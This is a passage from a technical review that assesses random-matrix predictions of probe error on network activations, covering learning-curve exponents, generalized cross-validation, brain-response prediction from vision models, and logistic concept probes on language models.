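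The general formula also failed when Σ was estimated from the data. For the pretrained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues replaced Σ with the sample covariance of all 50,000 training images, and the predictions were badly wrong for small nλ, even at moderate n. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, but a covariance estimated from 50,000 images has at most 50,000 nonzero eigenvalues. The formula then leaves out most of the low-variance directions, which act as a penalty on the real probe and keep κ away from zero.

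The same kind of substitution can succeed on easier data. Misiakiewicz and Saeed estimated the spectrum and alignment from 25,000 MNIST images, then used these estimates to predict the error of unpenalised regression with three standard kernels, for up to 20,000 training images. The predictions closely matched averages over 50 training sets. This is a success by the second standard, but it relies on population quantities estimated from a pool larger than the training set, whereas GCV needs no such pool.

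### Pretraining and learning-curve exponents

As the CIFAR exponents showed earlier, pretraining helped by improving alignment, even though it made the variances fall off more slowly. This contradicts the common intuition that pretraining makes labels easier to learn by compressing images into fewer dimensions.

The benefit of pretraining depends on the labels. On Fashion-MNIST, pretraining lowered the exponent for variance decay, a − 1, from 0.657 to 0.353, and better alignment barely offset this. The predicted learning rate, b − 1, rose from 0.195 to 0.204, and the measured rate rose from 0.166 to 0.188. On CIFAR-10, the measured rate almost tripled, perhaps because ImageNet photographs have more in common with CIFAR-10's colour photographs than with small grey pictures of clothes.

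Sample eigenvalues converge slowly to the population ones, so estimating the decay exponent a from a plot of them can mislead. Wei and colleagues instead used two averages that the local law predicts. With no penalty, the trace of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$ is close to 1/κ, and κ falls as $n^{-a}$. The trace divided by n therefore grows as $n^{a-1}$, and its slope against n on logarithmic axes is a − 1. They estimated the alignment exponent from how fast $y^\top(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$ grows as κ falls. In all seven combinations of network and dataset, the estimates imply that the squared weights $\beta_i^2$ increase with i, roughly as $i^{0.09}$ to $i^{0.47}$.

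The next table compares the resulting exponents with those from the other predictors. An exponent of 0.1 means the error falls as $n^{-0.1}$, and a negative exponent means the predicted error rises with $n$.

| Features and images | Measured | GCV | Spectrum and alignment (b − 1) | Spectrum only | Norm-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.195 | 0.008 | −0.121 |
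| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.162 | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.134 | −0.044 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.070 | −0.166 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained, Food-101 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.035 | −0.188 |

(A preprint by Wei and colleagues gives the measured Food-101 exponent as 0.985 in one table and 0.099 in another. The published version has 0.099 in both, so 0.985 was a misprint.)

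GCV and the estimate from spectrum and alignment agree to within 0.004 in every row, but both miss the measured exponent by 0.012 to 0.029 in three rows. They probably share a source of error, which would make their agreement poor evidence that either is right. Small errors in the exponent also matter a great deal for planning. Halving the Food-101 error takes about 1,100 times as many images if the exponent is 0.099 and about 3,500 times as many if it is 0.085.

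The exponent test was also easier than a real forecast. For each n, Wei and colleagues evaluated GCV at the penalty that gave the lowest measured test error, but a practitioner would not know which penalty that was. They also compared exponents and did not use experiments at small n to predict the error at large n.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, come closer to a forecast by predicting whole learning curves on real images from the covariance of the data and a polynomial decomposition of the labelling function. Their method covers standard kernels applied directly to images, for which they have an analytical approximation of the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. There is no such approximation for the activations of a trained network.

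### GCV compared with held-out labels

GCV meets the third standard, forecasting from what a practitioner has, only after the labels have been collected, because it estimates the error of a probe trained on those n labels. A team with 500 labels can compute GCV on random subsets and extrapolate the curve to 5,000 labels, but the theorem does not cover that extrapolation.

Once the labels exist, the obvious alternative is to hold some out for testing. This leaves fewer labels for training and gives a noisy error estimate. With 200 held-out examples and Gaussian errors, the estimated squared error has a relative standard deviation of 10%. Cross-validation tests on every label, but it trains each probe on fewer labels than the final probe uses. For a tuned ridge probe, this usually has a modest effect on the error estimate. In the earlier example with 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions and 2,048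 labels, five-fold cross-validation would overestimate the total error by about 7%.

Without a penalty, five-fold cross-validation can greatly overestimate test error. With 4,480 labels and 3,584 dimensions, least squares has a test error of about 5σ², but five-fold cross-validation fits each probe on only 3,584 labels. That equals the number of dimensions, and the expected error there is infinite. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) averages 5σ² in this case, with a relative standard deviation of about 5%.

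Held-out labels have the advantage in most other respects. They work for logistic probes and for any measure of performance, while GCV estimates the squared error of ridge regression and similar linear fits. Two recent probing studies show why this matters:

- *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trains logistic probes with 8,192 inputs on 100 examples, few enough to fit perfectly with or without a real signal. It measures accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, chooses the penalty in a second, nested layer of cross-validation, and reruns the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to find out what accuracy chance alone would give.
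- *Excess Separability* (2026) uses ridge regression on labels coded ±1, for which GCV would be available. But its measure is balanced accuracy, so it scores every example with a probe fitted on other folds.

For ridge probes, the leave-one-out identity offers a compromise that requires only one fit. It gives the score $x_i^\top\hat\beta_{-i}$ of every training example, and one can compute accuracy from those scores without assuming that they are Gaussian.

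GCV also requires independent examples, as the case of several tokens from one sentence showed, and it estimates error only on new data from the training distribution. A random hold-out set has the same two weaknesses. A researcher can address the first by splitting by document and the second by collecting the held-out labels from the data on which the probe will run, but GCV has no equivalent of the second remedy.

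GCV works well for choosing the penalty. Barenholtz used an efficient leave-one-out version to pick λ from 20 or 29 candidates within each training set, and kept separate data for the final score. Separate data are important because the lowest of many noisy error estimates tends to be too low, especially if the researcher also searches over layers.

Cross-validation and GCV also estimate slightly different errors. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) distinguishes the error of one fitted model from the average error over possible training sets, and notes that cross-validation estimates the average. The theorem of Wei and colleagues concerns the error of the fitted probe. In the proportional regime the two errors are usually close, because the error of a fitted model hardly varies between training sets.

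In slides for their paper, Wei and colleagues argue that measuring test error cannot replace a theory, because it does not explain why one representation works better than another. GCV alone does not explain this either, because the training error includes the effect of alignment without showing it separately. They explained the effect of pretraining by estimating variance decay and alignment separately. A researcher could do the same for a concept probe by fitting it on subsets of different sizes.

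## Vision-model activations used to predict brain recordings

Neuroscientists also fit linear probes, using brain recordings as the labels. They show an animal images and record how strongly its neurons respond. Then they pass the same images through a vision network and use linear regression to predict the neurons' responses from one layer's activations. In *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested whether the general error formula predicts how well these regressions perform.

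The activations came from 516 layers of 32 networks, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and recurrent networks modelled on the brain. The recordings came from four areas of the monkey visual cortex. Those from the early areas, V1 and V2, used 135 images of textures. Those from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which supports object recognition, used 3,200 pictures of objects on natural backgrounds.

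### The error as a sum over principal directions

The formula comes from *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* (2021). It is the general error formula without label noise, divided by the total variance of the responses:

$$\text{relative error}=\sum_i W_iE_i,\qquad E_i=\frac1{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\lambda_i}\right)^2,\qquad \gamma=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}.$$

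The alignment $W_i$ is the share of the responses' variance that lies along principal direction i. The learnability term $E_i$ is roughly the fraction of that share that the probe fails to predict after training on n images. $E_i$ depends on the eigenvalues, the penalty and n, but not on the brain data. Canatar and colleagues call each product $W_iE_i$ an error mode.

Their notation differs from the one used here, most confusingly in the letter p:

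| Quantity | Canatar and colleagues | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | p | n |
| Activation dimension | M | p |
| All images in the dataset | P | P |
| Ridge penalty in the formula | $\alpha_{\text{reg}}$ | nλ |
| Effective regularisation | κ | nκ |
| Alignment | $W_i$ | $\lambda_i\beta_i^2$ as a share of its sum over all directions |

(With many neurons, $\beta_i^2$ is summed over the neurons.)

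The formula has no noise term, although a neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. On a finite set of images, this omission doesn't affect the algebra. The activations have up to about a million dimensions and there are at most 3,200 images, so some weight vector reproduces every recorded response exactly, including the noise. The formula therefore treats the noise as signal, spread evenly over the principal directions on average. As a result, noisy recordings look like poor alignment. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) avoids this problem by using repeated measurements to find the reproducible part of the brain's responses and evaluating predictions against that part.

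### Predicted and measured error

For each layer, Canatar and colleagues trained an almost unpenalised ridge regression (λ = 10⁻¹⁴) on a random 60% of the images. They averaged the error over five such draws and compared it with the error predicted by the formula, which had no constants to fit. Across layers, the predicted errors matched the measured ones with an R² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2.

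These are strong results, but the 516 layers are not 516 independent tests, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and all the layers were tested on the same few images. The R² also doesn't give the typical prediction error for a single layer.

Canatar and colleagues compute the error over all images, including the training images, which an almost unpenalised probe fits exactly. Only the held-out 40% contribute to the error, so a probe that predicted zero for every held-out image would score about 0.4 rather than 1. A reported error of 0.2 therefore means that the probe fails to explain about half the variance on new images. The same factor applies to the predicted and measured errors, so it doesn't change the R².

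The formula uses only the directions that the images span, and 3,200 images span at most 3,200 directions. With 1,920 training images, the effective ratio is therefore at most 3,200/1,920, or 1.67, even when a million dimensions put the nominal p/n at about 500. The effective ratio is the same for the 135 textures. The main test covers many different layers, but at essentially one ratio.

In the supplement, Canatar and colleagues vary the training share. For selected layers of a ResNet-18, the predicted learning curves matched the measured ones in all four areas. Over all layers, the correlation between predicted and measured error fell steadily as the training share grew. They attribute this to the smallest eigenvalues, which a finite sample tends to underestimate. That explanation is less convincing here than it would be for images outside the dataset, because they measure the error on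 the same images from which they computed the eigenvalues. Two other causes seem more likely. When 90% of the 135 textures are used for training, only 13 or 14 images contribute to the error, which makes the measurement noisy. The formula also treats all images as equally hard to predict from the others, and images that are unusually easy or hard to predict matter more when few are left out.

The learning curves of different layers can cross. In IT, one late layer of the ResNet-18 had the lowest error of the plotted layers with few training images and the highest with many. The formula allows for this because low-variance directions contribute an almost constant error until the training set is large. A layer with most of its signal in high-variance directions therefore has low error early on but then improves little. The same could happen with concept probes, so the best layer at 100 labels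 may not be the best at 10,000.

### Different error modes behind the same score

A single error value hides how the error is distributed. Canatar and colleagues summarise the error modes $\widetilde W_i=W_iE_i$ by a radius and a dimension,

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i\widetilde W_i^2},\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_i\widetilde W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\widetilde W_i^2},\qquad \text{relative error}=R\sqrt D .$$

Suppose the error is 0.2. If four directions contribute 0.05 each, then R = 0.1 and D = 4. If a hundred directions contribute 0.002 each, then R = 0.02 and D = 100. In the first case the layer predicts a few large components of the responses badly, and in the second it predicts many components with a small error in each.

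Networks with similar errors differed in R and D, though less than Canatar and colleagues had expected. They did not determine whether the architectures or the mathematics of $E_i$ cause this.

### Swapping eigenvalues and alignment

The formula takes the eigenvalues and the alignment as separate inputs, so Canatar and colleagues could combine the eigenvalues of one layer with the alignment of another and calculate the error that a layer with both would have. They did this to find out why training helps.

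They compared a trained ResNet-50 with a randomly initialised one on the IT data. The random network's eigenvalues decayed much faster, but swapping in the trained network's eigenvalues hardly changed the predicted error. Swapping in the trained network's alignment lowered it a lot. Training therefore improved the prediction of IT by aligning the principal directions with the brain's responses. Wei and colleagues reached the same conclusion about pretraining from learning-curve exponents, but the swap is more direct evidence because it changes one factor at a time.

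The swap does not always favour alignment:

- For IT, late layers predict better than early ones, and the late layers' alignment accounts for much of the advantage.
- For V1, early layers predict better, and here the eigenvalues matter. Early eigenvalues gave a lower error with either layer's alignment.
- Networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to fool them) predict V1 better in their early layers. Their alignment lowered the V1 error at every depth, and in the late layers the eigenvalues mattered too.

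The V1 result may have more to do with the images than with the brain area. A layer's eigenvalues depend on the images, not on the recorded neurons, and they fell more slowly in early layers for the textures and in late layers for the object pictures. Since V1 was tested on textures and IT on objects, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the brain area.

The errors for swapped eigenvalues were also calculated, without fitting a regression. Fitting one would be easy, because the required matrix of inner products between images can be built from one layer's eigenvectors and another's eigenvalues. Swapping in new eigenvalues is the same as rescaling the activations along their principal directions. If the V1 calculation is right, rescaling a late layer this way should make it predict V1 about as well as an early one.

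### A finite set of images in place of the population

Canatar and colleagues computed the eigenvalues and alignments from all the images, including the responses to the held-out 40%. A researcher who has those responses can measure the error directly. The test therefore meets the second standard, a numerical match when the population quantities are known, but not the third.

Canatar and colleagues' test is also an easy version of the second standard. The formula failed at small penalties when Wei and colleagues estimated Σ from a sample. Canatar and colleagues had far fewer images and almost no penalty, but they could not have seen that failure because they measured the error on the same images that define the covariance. They confirmed that learned activations behave as the theory requires when a probe trains on a random part of a known set, but they acknowledge that the error for the true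 distribution of images may differ.

The formula is closely related to GCV. With no penalty and all but one of the P images in the training set, the held-out error it predicts works out to almost exactly GCV computed on all P images. For smaller n, it predicts the error from training on fewer images than are available. Practitioners usually want to predict the error with more images, which requires low-variance directions that cannot be found from the existing images.

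The evidence for V1 and V2 is limited. The dataset has only 135 textures, 81 for training and 54 for testing, so it can reveal at most 135 of the many directions in which the activations vary. The formula also predicts an average over training sets. The result from a single training set tends to be closer to that average when the set is larger, according to *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, which applies the same theory to populations of biological neurons. The lower R² for V1 and V2 could therefore be due to the small samples as much as to any fault in the theory. For V1, Canatar and colleagues also used a second dataset of 1,250 natural images, and again found that training the network improved the predictions only slightly. They had one dataset for each of the other three areas.

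Existing data would allow a real forecast. The recordings come from Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well their activations predict neural responses. According to *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023), Brain-Score's private test split for V1 and V2 contains about 70% of the original images. One could estimate eigenvalues and alignments from the public textures alone, predict the errors on the private ones, and compare those predictions with the measured errors.

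### Effective dimension as a rival predictor

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) offer a simpler account that ignores alignment. They used eigenvalues computed on 10,000 natural images to measure the effective dimension of 568 convolutional layers, mostly from ResNets. Layers with a higher effective dimension were clearly better at predicting the same recordings from 168 IT sites. The relationship was weaker in V2 and V4 and absent in monkey V1.

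Canatar and colleagues found no strong correlation in any of the four areas. Much of their disagreement with Elmoznino and Bonner comes from preprocessing. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each feature over all positions in the image before measuring its variance, and when Canatar and colleagues did the same, they too found a fairly strong relationship in IT. But averaging generally made the predictions worse, so it discards useful information. Elmoznino and Bonner found a weaker relationship without averaging. They also warn against comparing effective dimensions across very different architectures, and Canatar and colleagues used a mixed group of 32 networks.

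Both results are compatible with the formula. Effective dimension will track the error if the layers differ a lot in their eigenvalues and little in their alignment, and otherwise it won't. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) added a penalty during training to alter the networks' spectra. How well the networks predicted neurons appeared to depend more on the strength of this penalty than on the measured exponent of the spectrum, which suggests that the penalty affected something besides the exponent.

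For concept probes, effective dimension has the attraction of needing no labels, but it gives the same forecast for every concept.

### Later work on brain prediction

Later critics have mostly questioned what a good brain-prediction score means rather than the error formula. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues that the field adopted predictivity as a proxy for model quality and then overfitted to it. It describes a case in which the most predictive networks did not match key properties of the neural circuit.

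*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows that changing a network's internal activations can change its score even when its function stays fixed. For the top network on the Brain-Score neural leaderboard, the IT score varied from 0.618 to 0.719. This range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.075 range across the different trained networks in the comparison. On images and recording sites not used in the search for these changes, the range shrank to 0.039, so much of the effect was specific to the data used. A probe's accuracy could vary in the same way between two networks with identical outputs.

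As with probing and steering in language models, good prediction does not guarantee control. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that networks that predict neurons' responses well can still fail when researchers use them to generate images that drive those neurons.

Two of the original researchers, Canatar and Chung (2024), have since moved from predicting neurons to reading out a labelled concept, the orientation of striped patterns. In *Statistical Mechanics of Support Vector Regression*, they study probes that ignore errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. For Gaussian activations with any covariance, they derive the average error and show that the tolerance moves the double-descent peak from n = p to a larger number of labels. When both methods were tuned, ridge regression always did better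 than these probes. They then used ResNet activations to read out orientation while the patterns' phase and stripe width also varied. Deeper layers gave more precise readings in randomly initialised networks, but the middle layers were best in networks trained on natural images. They report that the theory agreed well with experiments on real data, despite its Gaussian assumption.

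## Concept probes on language models with few labels

Concept probes on language models are usually tuned logistic regressions trained on yes-or-no labels, unlike the nearly unpenalised regressions used for brain recordings. Gao and colleagues make the most direct comparison between random-matrix theory and such probes. They benchmark a probing method called RAPTOR, set out a theory of logistic probes with few labels, and check the theory against real activations.

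### The method and its accuracy

RAPTOR is the penalised logistic recipe described at the start, with the penalty selected from 100 values spanning six orders of magnitude. It fits the final probe on the training and validation examples together, then divides each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. This gives a direction in the original activation space that researchers can use for steering.

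The benchmark covers six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama-3.1 families. Three of the six datasets label whether statements are true, covering cities (Cities), common claims (Common) and edited facts (CounterFact). The other three label the sentiment of film reviews (STSA), hate speech (HateXplain) and sarcastic headlines (Sarcasm). Each result is an average over five random splits. The table compares RAPTOR with a nonlinear method (xRFM), a method that averages many estimated directions (GCS), a logistic probe with a fixed weak penalty, and the difference of the class means.

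| Method | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer | Stability of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| xRFM | 81.9% | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| GCS | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |

(Stability is the average cosine between directions from repeated fits, for three of the six models.)

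Tuning the penalty raises accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points. Accuracy differs far more from one concept to another. RAPTOR's best-layer accuracy is at least 98.8% on Cities for every model, but 72 to 75% on Common.

RAPTOR's lead over xRFM also depends on how one splits the data. On CounterFact, its best-layer accuracy was 1.94 points higher when Gao and colleagues split the statements at random, but only 0.01 points higher when they kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split. Surprisingly, grouping by subject raised the accuracy of both methods, RAPTOR's from 84.3% to 85.8% and xRFM's from 82.3% to 85.8%. A likely reason is that the dataset contains true and false statements about the same subject. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe that has memorised the subject's label gets the test statement wrong. Having related examples on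 both sides of a split can therefore lower a probe's measured accuracy as well as raise it.

### Why logistic probes need different mathematics

If some weights classify every training example correctly, scaling them up brings the logistic loss closer to zero without changing any classification, so no finite weights minimise the loss. Most of the training sets that Gao and colleagues checked were separable in this way. Labels can be separable without reflecting a real concept. When n and p are large and n is below 2p, a linear rule can almost certainly separate labels assigned by coin flips.

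With a penalty on the weights, the logistic fit has a finite solution again, but no closed formula. The ridge derivations started from the matrix $(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which doesn't depend on the labels. In a logistic fit, each example's influence on the weights depends on its current score, which in turn depends on the weights.

Gao and colleagues analyse this fit in a Gaussian teacher-student model. The p coordinates of an activation x are independent standard normals, a unit vector v is the concept direction, and the "teacher" assigns the label +1 with probability

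$$L(r\,v^\top x),\qquad L(t)=\frac1{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Fewer labels contradict the concept as r increases. The "student" is a logistic probe with penalty λ and no intercept. Two numbers describe its weights $\hat w$, the component along the concept, $\alpha=v^\top\hat w$, and the length σ of the perpendicular component. (Earlier sections used σ for label noise.) As n and p grow in proportion, α and σ converge to fixed values.

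The proof relies on a result called the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. In outline:

1. Write each example's loss as a maximum over an auxiliary number between 0 and 1, which at the solution is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label. The objective is then linear in the matrix of activations.
2. Split each activation into its part along v, which determines the label, and the rest, which is Gaussian noise independent of the label.
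3. Use the theorem to replace the noise matrix with two random vectors. In the limit this leaves α and σ unchanged.
4. Solve the simpler problem. It depends on the weights only through α and σ, and each example contributes a separate one-dimensional problem.

Gao and colleagues adapt the final theorem of Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi (2019) and assume that the resulting equations have only one solution.

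### The equations for α and σ

The equations are easiest to read in terms of margins, where an example's margin is its score times its label. Let $G=y\,v^\top x$ be the margin under the true concept direction. A probe trained without this example would give it the margin $m=\alpha G+\sigma H$, where H is an independent standard normal. Training on the example raises its margin to f, the solution of

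$$f=m+\theta\,L(-f).$$

The increase is largest for examples that the probe gets wrong. In a form equivalent to the one Gao and colleagues give, the three unknowns α, σ and θ solve

$$\lambda\alpha=\mathbb E\big[G\,L(-f)\big],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac np\,\mathbb E\big[(f-m)^2\big],\qquad \frac p{n\theta}=\lambda+\mathbb E\Big[\frac h{1+\theta h}\Big],$$

with $h=L(f)L(-f)$. The equation for λα balances the penalty against the pull of the data along the concept. The one for σ² says that the probe picks up more noise when training has to move the margins further. The remaining one sets θ, which measures how strongly an example affects its own score. With squared loss, h would equal 1 and this equation would become the quadratic already derived for ridge regression on uncorrelated features.

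The accuracy on new examples then depends only on r and the ratio α/σ:

$$\text{accuracy}=2\,\mathbb E\big[L(rZ)\,\Phi(\alpha Z/\sigma)\big],$$

with Z standard normal. The cosine between the probe and the concept direction is $\alpha/\sqrt{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$. Two probes trained on independent samples share the part along v, while their perpendicular parts point in unrelated directions, so the cosine between them is about

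$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The equations generally have to be solved numerically, but two related cases have closed forms when the labels are noiseless. With a very strong penalty, the logistic probe points along the average of label times activation, and the agreement between independent probes is $\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi+p/n}$. For ridge regression on ±1 labels with the best penalty, the earlier formula gives the agreement, with signal variance 2/π and noise variance 1 − 2/π.

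| p/n | Agreement, strong penalty | Accuracy, strong penalty | Agreement, best ridge | Accuracy, best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 62% | 0.15 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 71% | 0.48 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 82% | 0.85 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 88% | 0.94 | 92% |

Probes recover real concepts much better than these numbers imply. The spacing between the Cities accuracies reported by Gao and colleagues implies about 300 test statements per split, which leaves about 1,200 for the final fit. Llama-3.1-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so p/n is about 6.8. At that ratio, uncorrelated features would limit accuracy to about 60%, even with noiseless labels. The measured accuracy was 99.9% at the best layer and 96.5% on average over layers.

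The mismatch is unsurprising because real activations are correlated. Gao and colleagues use their model to explain how the penalty affects accuracy and stability, and do not present it as a realistic description of activations.

### The test on real activations

They tested whether predicted probe accuracy follows the same trend as measured accuracy in 12 settings, combining two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), three datasets (STSA, Common and HateXplain) and two layers (10 and 20). In each setting, they trained probes on six fractions of the training pool, with five random subsamples per fraction. The median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy across the settings was 0.86 (Spearman) and 0.90 (Pearson). They concluded that accuracy depends largely on n/p, not on the absolute size of n.

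This is much weaker evidence for the theory than it sounds, mainly because the predictions don't come from the equations for α and σ. An appendix describes how Gao and colleagues constructed them:

- They train an auxiliary classifier by cross-fitting, so that each example gets a score U from a classifier that has not seen it. U stands in for the true concept score.
- They train the probe on the subsample and regress its scores on U. The slope estimates the signal part and the spread of the residuals estimates the noise part.
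- They put these two estimates into the accuracy formula.

The predictor can therefore be computed only after fitting the probe whose accuracy it predicts, and n, p and λ affect the prediction only through that probe. At most, the test supports the last step of the theory, from α/σ to accuracy. It does not check whether the equations give the right α/σ for a given number of labels, which a practitioner would need to know.

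For each setting, Gao and colleagues also computed the correlation at every penalty in a grid and reported it for the penalty that gave the highest rank correlation. With the loss summed over examples, the selected penalties range from 1/3 to 100,000. In six of the 12 settings, the selected penalty was 100,000, ten times the strongest in RAPTOR's own tuning range, so RAPTOR would never have chosen the probes in those settings.

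A high correlation is also easy to get with only six points per setting. Accuracy generally rises with more labels, so any predictor that rises too will correlate with it. If measured accuracy rose at every step, the number of labels alone would have a rank correlation of 1, and the theory-based predictor fell short of that in eight settings. Two unrelated rankings of six points would reach the lowest value, 0.60, by chance about one time in eight, and picking the best penalty makes this more likely. Comparing the formula with the number of labels alone would have shown whether the formula adds anything.

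This design cannot support the conclusion about n/p, because p is fixed within each setting and n/p is therefore just n divided by a constant. Distinguishing n/p from n requires changing p while keeping n fixed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* describes a design that does this by training probes on either one layer or all layers joined together, which for Llama-3.1-8B raises p from 4,096 to more than 130,000. But joining layers also adds information, so varying p by keeping random subsets of one layer's coordinates would be a cleaner test. According to the formula for correlated features, n/p should predict accuracy less well than n, because most of the extra dimensions carry little variance and the probe's accuracy depends on how many labels it has for each direction that matters.

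*Before the Choice* (2026) has the same limitation, but it shows how steeply a probe's score can rise with n even when n is far below the number of dimensions. With 5,376 dimensions, a probe's score on a control task rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A researcher who had stopped at 218 examples might have concluded that the activations hardly represent the information. When a probe fails with so few labels, it is worth checking whether the same probe can recover information known to be in the activations.

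### What the stability scores measure

Gao and colleagues measured directional stability in 18 combinations of model and dataset, covering 768 layers. For each layer, they fitted every method 20 times, dropping a random 20% of the training and validation examples each time, and averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of fits. The medians are in the table of methods above.

The agreement formula does not apply to these scores, because it assumes independent samples. Two runs that each keep 80% of the same pool share, on average, 80% of their examples. For a strongly penalised probe, which averages over examples, the noise parts of two runs that share a fraction s of their data have a cosine of s. The expected cosine between the probes is then

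$$\frac{\alpha^2+s\,\sigma^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With random labels there is no concept to find and α is 0, but the formula still gives a stability of 0.80. It also implies that a score of 0.90 corresponds to an agreement of only 0.50 between independent samples. Probes with weaker penalties share less of their noise. The fixed-penalty probe scored as low as 0.68 on one dataset with Gemma-7B, so 0.80 isn't a strict floor, and RAPTOR's 0.90 could correspond to an independent-sample agreement anywhere between 0.50 and 0.90. Training on two disjoint halves of the data would measure this agreement directly, but it would halve n.

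The choice of coordinates may also inflate the scores. RAPTOR converts its weights back to the original space by dividing each by the coordinate's standard deviation. If a few coordinates barely vary in some layer, their weights become very large and can dominate the cosine regardless of the others. This might explain why the most stable layer's score rounded to 1.00 at two decimals in most settings.

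The ranking of the methods is more informative than their scores. In the teacher-student model, every linear probe is the concept direction plus noise with no preferred direction, so the more stable of two methods is always the more accurate. RAPTOR and the fixed-penalty probe fit this pattern, since tuning improved both accuracy and stability. The difference of means was the most stable method but the least accurate, contrary to the model's prediction.

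Correlated features explain the exception. Mai and Liao show that for two Gaussian clusters with a common covariance Σ and means ±μ, the fitted weights point on average along $(\lambda I+cΣ)^{-1}\mu$, where c is a constant that depends on the loss and the data. When the penalty λ is small, this is the direction that predicts best, and when λ is very large, it is the difference of means, μ. The closer two independent probes are to this average direction, the more they agree, but the average direction may differ from the concept direction β. It tilts further if the informative directions are non-Gaussian. High stability therefore means that more labels would change the direction little, though the direction may still be wrong.

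Steering offers a separate check on the probe's direction. Gao and colleagues' main measure of success is whether the probe's own output reaches a target probability. They calculate the steering strength so that it does, so the success they report in every case is guaranteed whatever the direction. A more useful measure comes from a blinded evaluation, in which a language model rated the target sentiment of film-related text on a scale from 1 to 10. Over 160 cases with valid outputs in all conditions, the rating was 1.74 without steering, 2.14 with GCS directions and 2.88 with RAPTOR directions. RAPTOR's directions have a clear advantage, but the effect is small in absolute terms.

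### Other random-matrix work on text and language models

Other groups avoid the logistic equations by training classifiers with squared loss. They usually model activations as two Gaussian clusters, $x=y\mu+z$, where $z$ has independent standard normal coordinates. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) describes a model's table of token embeddings in the same way. Under this assumption, a ridge classifier's score on a new example is Gaussian, and explicit formulas for its mean and variance give the accuracy.

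*High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (El Firdoussi and Seddik, 2024) uses this approach to study wrong labels, which are common in concept datasets. If a fraction ε of the labels in each class is flipped, the average score is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, while the noise from having few examples stays the same. With a strong penalty, this is equivalent to having only $(1-2\varepsilon)^2n$ correct labels, so flipping 10% of the labels has the same effect as discarding 36% of the examples.

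When the two classes have different flip rates, a standard correction reweights the labels so that the training loss matches the clean-label loss on average. El Firdoussi and Seddik show that this correction can reduce accuracy when the dimension p is comparable to the number of examples n. In their example, with flip rates of 40% and 30%, the correction multiplies the labels by 3 to 3.7, and by their formula the noise term becomes 11 times as large as with clean labels. With 5,000 examples, this hardly matters in 50 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions accuracy is poor. Choosing the weights to maximise the predicted accuracy works better, and they report consistent improvements on real data with many wrong labels.

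Having few labels matters less if a classifier for a related task already exists. In *α-LoRA*, El Firdoussi, Chayti and colleagues (2025) derive the accuracy of a ridge classifier that starts from a multiple of that classifier's weights, and find that the best multiple is generally not 1. Their example has 1,000 dimensions, 5,000 examples of the old task and 40 of the new one. With a strong penalty, the 40 new examples alone would give about 55% accuracy. The old classifier alone would give about 71% if the two concept directions have a cosine of 0.8, and the best possible accuracy is 79%. When fine-tuning language models, they estimate the multiple with an algorithm instead of the formula.

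El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, come closer to a test on text. They derive the accuracy of a ridge classifier trained on a mixture of real and generated examples. The generator uses the sample covariance of the real data, so its examples contain the errors described by the Marchenko-Pastur law, which lowers accuracy even when the labels are right. The formula matched simulations on Gaussian data. For real text, they used Amazon reviews with 400 features and 800 real examples (p/n = 0.5), and added generated examples with 20% wrong labels. As predicted, the generated examples helped when a perfect filter removed the wrong labels, but helped little without a filter.

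Their language-model experiments are larger but fit the formula's assumptions less closely. In one, they fine-tuned Falcon 2-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 5,000 human-written preference examples and up to 35,000 synthetic ones, some with the preferred answer swapped. In the other, they used about 120,000 generated questions and answers. Both reproduced the predicted trends: safety improved steadily when the filter was good, and the better generator helped more. But the experiments trained whole networks, and the accuracy formula describes a linear classifier on fixed features, so it gives no predicted values to compare with these results.

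## Compressing activations before probing

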